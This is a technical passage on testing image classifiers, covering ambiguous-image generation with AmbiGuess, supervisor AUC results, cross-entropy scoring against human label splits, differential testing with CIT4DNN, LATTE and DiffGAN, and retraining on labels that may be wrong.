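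Ambiguous images can be used to test supervisors, which are programs that flag predictions the system should not trust. These tests require many ambiguous images, and ordinary datasets contain few, so Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess to generate them.

### How AmbiGuess makes an ambiguous digit

1. The tool trains an autoencoder on two classes only. In a latent space shared by all ten digits, the straight line from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s, and an image from the middle of that line would be a clear 4.
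2. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell encoded images from vectors drawn from two chosen normal distributions, one per class. These might be centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder learns to fool the discriminator, so each class gathers around its own centre and leaves a gap between them. This makes it a regularised adversarial autoencoder.
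3. AmbiGuess divides the gap into a grid. For the middle of each cell, it takes the discriminator's outputs for the two classes and scales them to add up to one. It drops the cells where one class is too dominant.
4. It picks one of the remaining cells at random, favouring those where a small step changes the image most, and decodes a random point from that cell.
5. It labels the new image in the same way, with one probability for each class, and discards it if the two probabilities are too far apart.

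For test images, Weiss and colleagues allowed a difference of at most 0.25 between the two class probabilities, so the most uneven label is 62.5/37.5. They trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes and released 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. AmbiGuess does not use the classifier under test, so its images do not depend on where that classifier's decision boundary lies.

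The probabilistic labels are less reliable than they look. The discriminator was trained to tell encoded images from sampled vectors, and Weiss and colleagues kept only autoencoders for which it could barely do so. They also required the discriminator to favour the right class for more than 90% of ordinary images. This tests whether it ranks the two classes correctly on clear digits, but not whether six in ten people would choose the first class for an image labelled 60/40.

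### Are the images ambiguous to people?

Weiss and colleagues validated the images mainly with classifiers, training four kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess images. On the ambiguous MNIST test images, the networks ranked the label's more probable class first in 53% of cases and in the top two in 98%. The two highest-scoring classes were the intended pair for 95% of these images and for 87% of the Fashion-MNIST ones.

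These networks had been trained on 20,000 images made by AmbiGuess. Networks trained only on ordinary images ranked the two intended labels highest for 32% of the ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous clothes. Weiss and colleagues expected a drop, because the images are unfamiliar to such networks as well as ambiguous. The high figures therefore mainly show that a network can learn AmbiGuess's labels, which people might not agree with.

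The study also treats high entropy in the classifiers' scores as a sign of ambiguity. The average on the ambiguous digits was 1.22, compared with 0.88 for AmbiguousMNIST, an earlier dataset by Mukhoti and colleagues. Each label in the study's dataset covers two classes, so its entropy can be at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. The classifiers' average is above both limits, so they must have given some of their scores to digits outside the intended pair. Beyond a certain point, higher entropy is evidence of confusion rather than a good two-way ambiguity.

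Weiss and colleagues also looked through 300 random images from each dataset. They considered only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid, such as a plain 0 with a faint line inside it that had apparently led the discriminator to detect a 1. Many of the clothing images were overlays of two items, since most pairs of classes have no real item halfway between them. They left a comparison with human raters to future work.

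The later study by Wei and colleagues, described earlier, makes it more plausible that such a comparison would support AmbiGuess's labels for digits. People in that study often disagreed about images steered between two digits, and mostly chose one of the intended two. But those images came from a different generator, so AmbiGuess's labels still need checking.

### Different supervisors catch different problems

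Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors on ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial and invalid images. Corrupted images are ordinary ones with noise, blur or similar damage that doesn't change the class. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a supervisor gives a higher warning score to a random problem image than to a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

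| Supervisor | MNIST, ambiguous | MNIST, corrupted | Fashion-MNIST, ambiguous | Fashion-MNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax scores | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the average scores of 20 networks | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Unusual activity inside the network (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

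Supervisors that use the classifier's scores detected ambiguous inputs very well but damaged inputs less well. MDSA, which measures how far the network's internal activity on an input is from its activity on training images of the predicted class, did the opposite. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a system needs several supervisors.

This contrast comes partly from the experiment's design. The classifiers had been trained on AmbiGuess images, so MDSA, which flags unfamiliar images, tended not to flag ambiguous ones. Its AUC of 0.31 means that it usually rated them as more familiar than ordinary digits. A classifier in real use may never have seen ambiguous images. The score-based supervisors could then do worse, because the classifier would not have been trained to give uncertain predictions for such images, and MDSA could do better, because the images would be new.

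The images were also chosen to be nearly evenly split. A supervisor with an AUC of 0.97 on them might miss many images that one person in five would label differently from the rest.

### Scoring a classifier against people's answers

If a tester knows how people divide over an image, the classifier itself can be tested on it too. Its scores should match the division. A common measure is the cross-entropy

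H(q, p) = −Σ q_c ln p_c,

where q_c is the share of people who choose class c and p_c is the classifier's score for that class. It is lowest when the scores equal the shares.

Suppose 60% of people read an image as a 9 and 40% as a 4. One classifier gives the two digits scores of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives 0.55 and 0.45. The first classifier's cross-entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.99 + 0.4 ln 0.01) = 0.006 + 1.842 = 1.85. The second's is 0.359 + 0.319 = 0.68. The next table compares these values with those from the usual method, which treats "9" as the only right answer.

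| Scores for "9" and "4" | Cross-entropy with the label "9" | Cross-entropy with 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Both of the original classifiers predict "9", so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The overconfident one does much better when compared with a single label but much worse when compared with the human answers, where even a classifier that narrowly prefers "4" beats it. The best possible result against the human answers is 0.67 rather than zero, because no set of scores can remove the disagreement between people.

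Cross-entropy penalizes very small scores heavily. If the first classifier had given "4" a score of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its cross-entropy would have risen from 1.85 to 2.76, although few users would notice the difference. A tester who cares less about such extremes could instead sum the squared differences between scores and shares.

The method also assumes that people disagree because the image is ambiguous, as is usually the case with digits. If people disagree about an electric ray because they have never seen one, a classifier that confidently names it may be right, and matching their answers would make it worse.

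### How many answers does such a label need?

The number of raters needed depends on what the tester wants to learn. Estimating a 60/40 split between two labels to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 92 raters (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). A margin of five points takes about 370. CIFAR-10H has roughly 51 answers per image, which gives a margin of about 13 points for the same split.

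Far fewer raters are enough to detect the overconfident classifier in the example. It gets the better score only if more than 87% of the collected answers are "9", which happens 36% of the time with two raters and 8% of the time with five.

A tester can compare two classifiers over a whole set of images with only one person's answer per image. Cross-entropy is an average over people's answers, so a randomly chosen person's answer gives the right value on average, and the sampling error shrinks as the set grows. For this comparison, a fixed budget is better spent on more images than on more raters per image.

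However, a tester can't estimate from a few raters how much of the result was unavoidable. Two raters either agree or split evenly. For an image that 60% of people would label one way and 40% another, the entropy of two raters' labels averages 0.33, half the true value of 0.67. The tester would therefore blame the classifier for disagreement among people. With 50 raters, this error nearly disappears.

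### Letting two classifiers check each other

An easier way to test without an expected label is to give the same image to two classifiers and report a failure when they disagree. If a search turns a 9 into a clear 4 and both classifiers return "4", this test raises no false alarm, but it also misses every case where both return the same wrong label.

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) used this test to study rare inputs. The tool divides each dimension of a VAE's latent space into 20 intervals of equal probability, then builds a set of vectors that covers every combination of intervals for any three dimensions. It can restrict the vectors to those of unusual length, which random sampling would produce only about once in 10,000 draws.

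The two classifiers disagreed on 768 of 14,658 images (5.2%) from the central 99% of the MNIST latent space, and on 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) from the rare vectors. The disagreement rate also rose for house numbers, from 18.6% to 24.6%, but only slightly for clothing, from 24.4% to 27.0%. In the CIT4DNN study, Dola and colleagues take this to suggest that faults become more common as inputs become rarer.

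Malformed or ambiguous images could also explain the rise. A decoder is trained on few such vectors, and the study measured realism only for the central region. Dola and colleagues expect vectors too far out to produce images unlike the training data. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the increase consists of classifier errors.

Duan and colleagues ran the same kind of test with LATTE, which moves a seed part of the way towards an image of another class. They started from seeds on which both classifiers agreed and generated 10,000 images per dataset. The table shows how often the classifiers disagreed on these images, averaged over ten runs. The first column is the sum of the two classifiers' error rates on the ordinary test set. This sum is an upper limit on how often they can disagree on that set, because when they disagree, at least one of them must contradict the official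 label.

| | Highest possible rate on ordinary images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 6.8% | 27.0% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.4% | 24.6% | 49.9% |

On MNIST, LATTE found 2,756 images on which two classifiers, with test accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67%, disagreed. If each image had a single right label, at least one classifier would be wrong every time, and their average error rate on LATTE's images would be at least 13.8%, compared with 1.1% on ordinary digits. That is possible, because unfamiliar images can expose weaknesses that don't show up on a test set. But if many of the images are ambiguous between the two predicted digits, neither classifier is necessarily wrong on those images. If many show no digit, neither prediction can be right, and the disagreement reveals little about how well the classifiers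 recognize digits.

Duan and colleagues recommend comparing two models, especially where the correct label may be ambiguous or unavailable. This makes sense when the label is unavailable, but disagreement between the models is weakest as evidence of a fault when the label is ambiguous.

The problem grows as the classifiers improve. In the one-dimensional example, with class A centred on −2 and class B on 2, two good classifiers might have their boundaries at −0.1 and 0.1. They disagree only about images between those points, and between 40% and 60% of people see an A in each of these images. If a poor classifier with its boundary at −1 is instead compared with the ideal one at 0, on average 86% of people would side with the ideal classifier on the ordinary images where the two disagree. A disagreement is therefore good evidence of an error when one classifier is clearly worse, but the tester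 probably already knows that it is worse.

In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) did show such images to people. Their tool searches the latent space of a GAN for varied images on which two classifiers give very different scores. It then discards images that the GAN's discriminator rejects or that differ too much from every training image. Three experts judged samples of 377 to 384 images for each pair of classifiers, and an image counted as valid if at least two of them accepted it. They were told to reject equal blends of two digits and digits they could not classify by consensus.

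The experts accepted between 80% and 91% of the MNIST images, depending on the pair of classifiers, and 71% and 78% for the two CIFAR-10 pairs. This is the best evidence here that disagreements often reveal errors, since at least one classifier must be wrong if they disagree on an image that shows one clear digit. The evidence is not conclusive because the experts judged whether images were valid, and the results don't include the class they saw. Two experts could accept the same image while reading it as different digits, and an image that 60% of people read as one digit and 40% as another might be accepted as a slightly untidy 9.

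The result may not carry over to LATTE, because DiffGAN filters its images and searches for strong disagreement, while LATTE deliberately mixes in another class and uses no such filter. Showing a few hundred of LATTE's disagreements to raters would give a separate figure.

Besides counting faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues use disagreements between two classifiers to train a program that chooses which one to trust for a given image. They report that the program chooses more accurately after training on DiffGAN's images than on a rival tool's. Evenly ambiguous images would presumably contribute little to this training, since neither classifier's answer is better.

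### What a decision boundary can tell a developer

Tools such as SINVAD and Mimicry search for a classifier's decision boundary. Boundary images are useful because they accurately show how the classifier behaves, whatever the right label may be. They show a developer what kind of change turns a "4" into a "9", and Kang and colleagues propose using such searches to find classes that a network has trouble distinguishing. A developer could also check whether the boundary has moved between two versions of a classifier.

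The objection is that every classifier that uses more than one class, even a perfect one, has a boundary, so finding an image with equal scores for "4" and "9" does not reveal a fault. In the one-dimensional example, the poor and the ideal classifier each have an image with equal scores, though almost everyone sees an A in the poor classifier's image and only half do in the ideal classifier's.

Weiss and colleagues suggest a way to judge a classifier by its decision boundary. If ambiguous images separate two classes, a good classifier's boundary should run through them. Where the boundary runs elsewhere, the classifier must be misclassifying the clear images that lie between the boundary and the ambiguous ones. A tester would therefore show boundary images to raters and hope that they disagree, whereas the usual aim is to find images whose label is certain.

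This can be measured by how far the raters' split is from even. In the example, the distance from one half is 0.48 for the poor classifier, 0.10 for the good one and zero for the ideal one. Unlike support for the expected label, this distance does not depend on which class the search started from.

The measure needs plenty of raters, because two can easily agree on an image that would divide a larger group evenly. It also needs two classes with ambiguous images between them. The boundary between bags and shoes may run only through images that show neither, and raters who can't recognise anything provide no split to measure.

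### Retraining on labels that may be wrong

Testers often want to add failures to the training data so that the classifier stops making the same mistakes. Weiss and colleagues expect this to help when the classifier mislabels clear images, but not necessarily when the images are ambiguous. Inherited labels are another risk, because many reported failures no longer show the expected class.

Suppose a tester adds 300 clear 4s labelled "9" to the MNIST training set, which contains about 6,000 fours. If the new images look just like ordinary 4s, the classifier fits the data best by giving "9" a score of about 0.05 for all of them, and it still predicts "4". But the 4s that a search produces usually have an unusual feature, such as a nearly closed top. Among images with that feature, the wrong labels may outnumber the right ones, and the classifier would learn to call them 9s. Retraining would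 then reduce accuracy on the kind of image it was meant to help with, and the ordinary test set might hardly show the drop.

The direction of the search matters too. With the poor classifier in the one-dimensional example, a search from A adds images near z = −1 labelled "A". That label is right for almost all of them, and adding them moves the boundary towards the correct position. A search from B adds similar images labelled "B", which moves the boundary back. If the tester adds equal numbers of both, the benefit could disappear.

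AmbiGuess offers some indirect evidence that training on many ambiguous images need not do much damage to ordinary performance. Adding its 20,000 ambiguous training images lowered average accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits from 97.42% to 96.98%, while accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 88.37% to 88.43%. But AmbiGuess labels its images as ambiguous, whereas with inherited labels, a shape between a 4 and a 9, or even a clear 4, can be labelled as definitely a 9.

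A tester could measure the effect of wrong labels by retraining two copies of the classifier on the same generated images, one with the inherited labels and the other with the share of raters who chose each label. The test set for comparing them should include human-labelled generated images that were not used to train either copy, because the harm from wrong labels is most likely to appear there.
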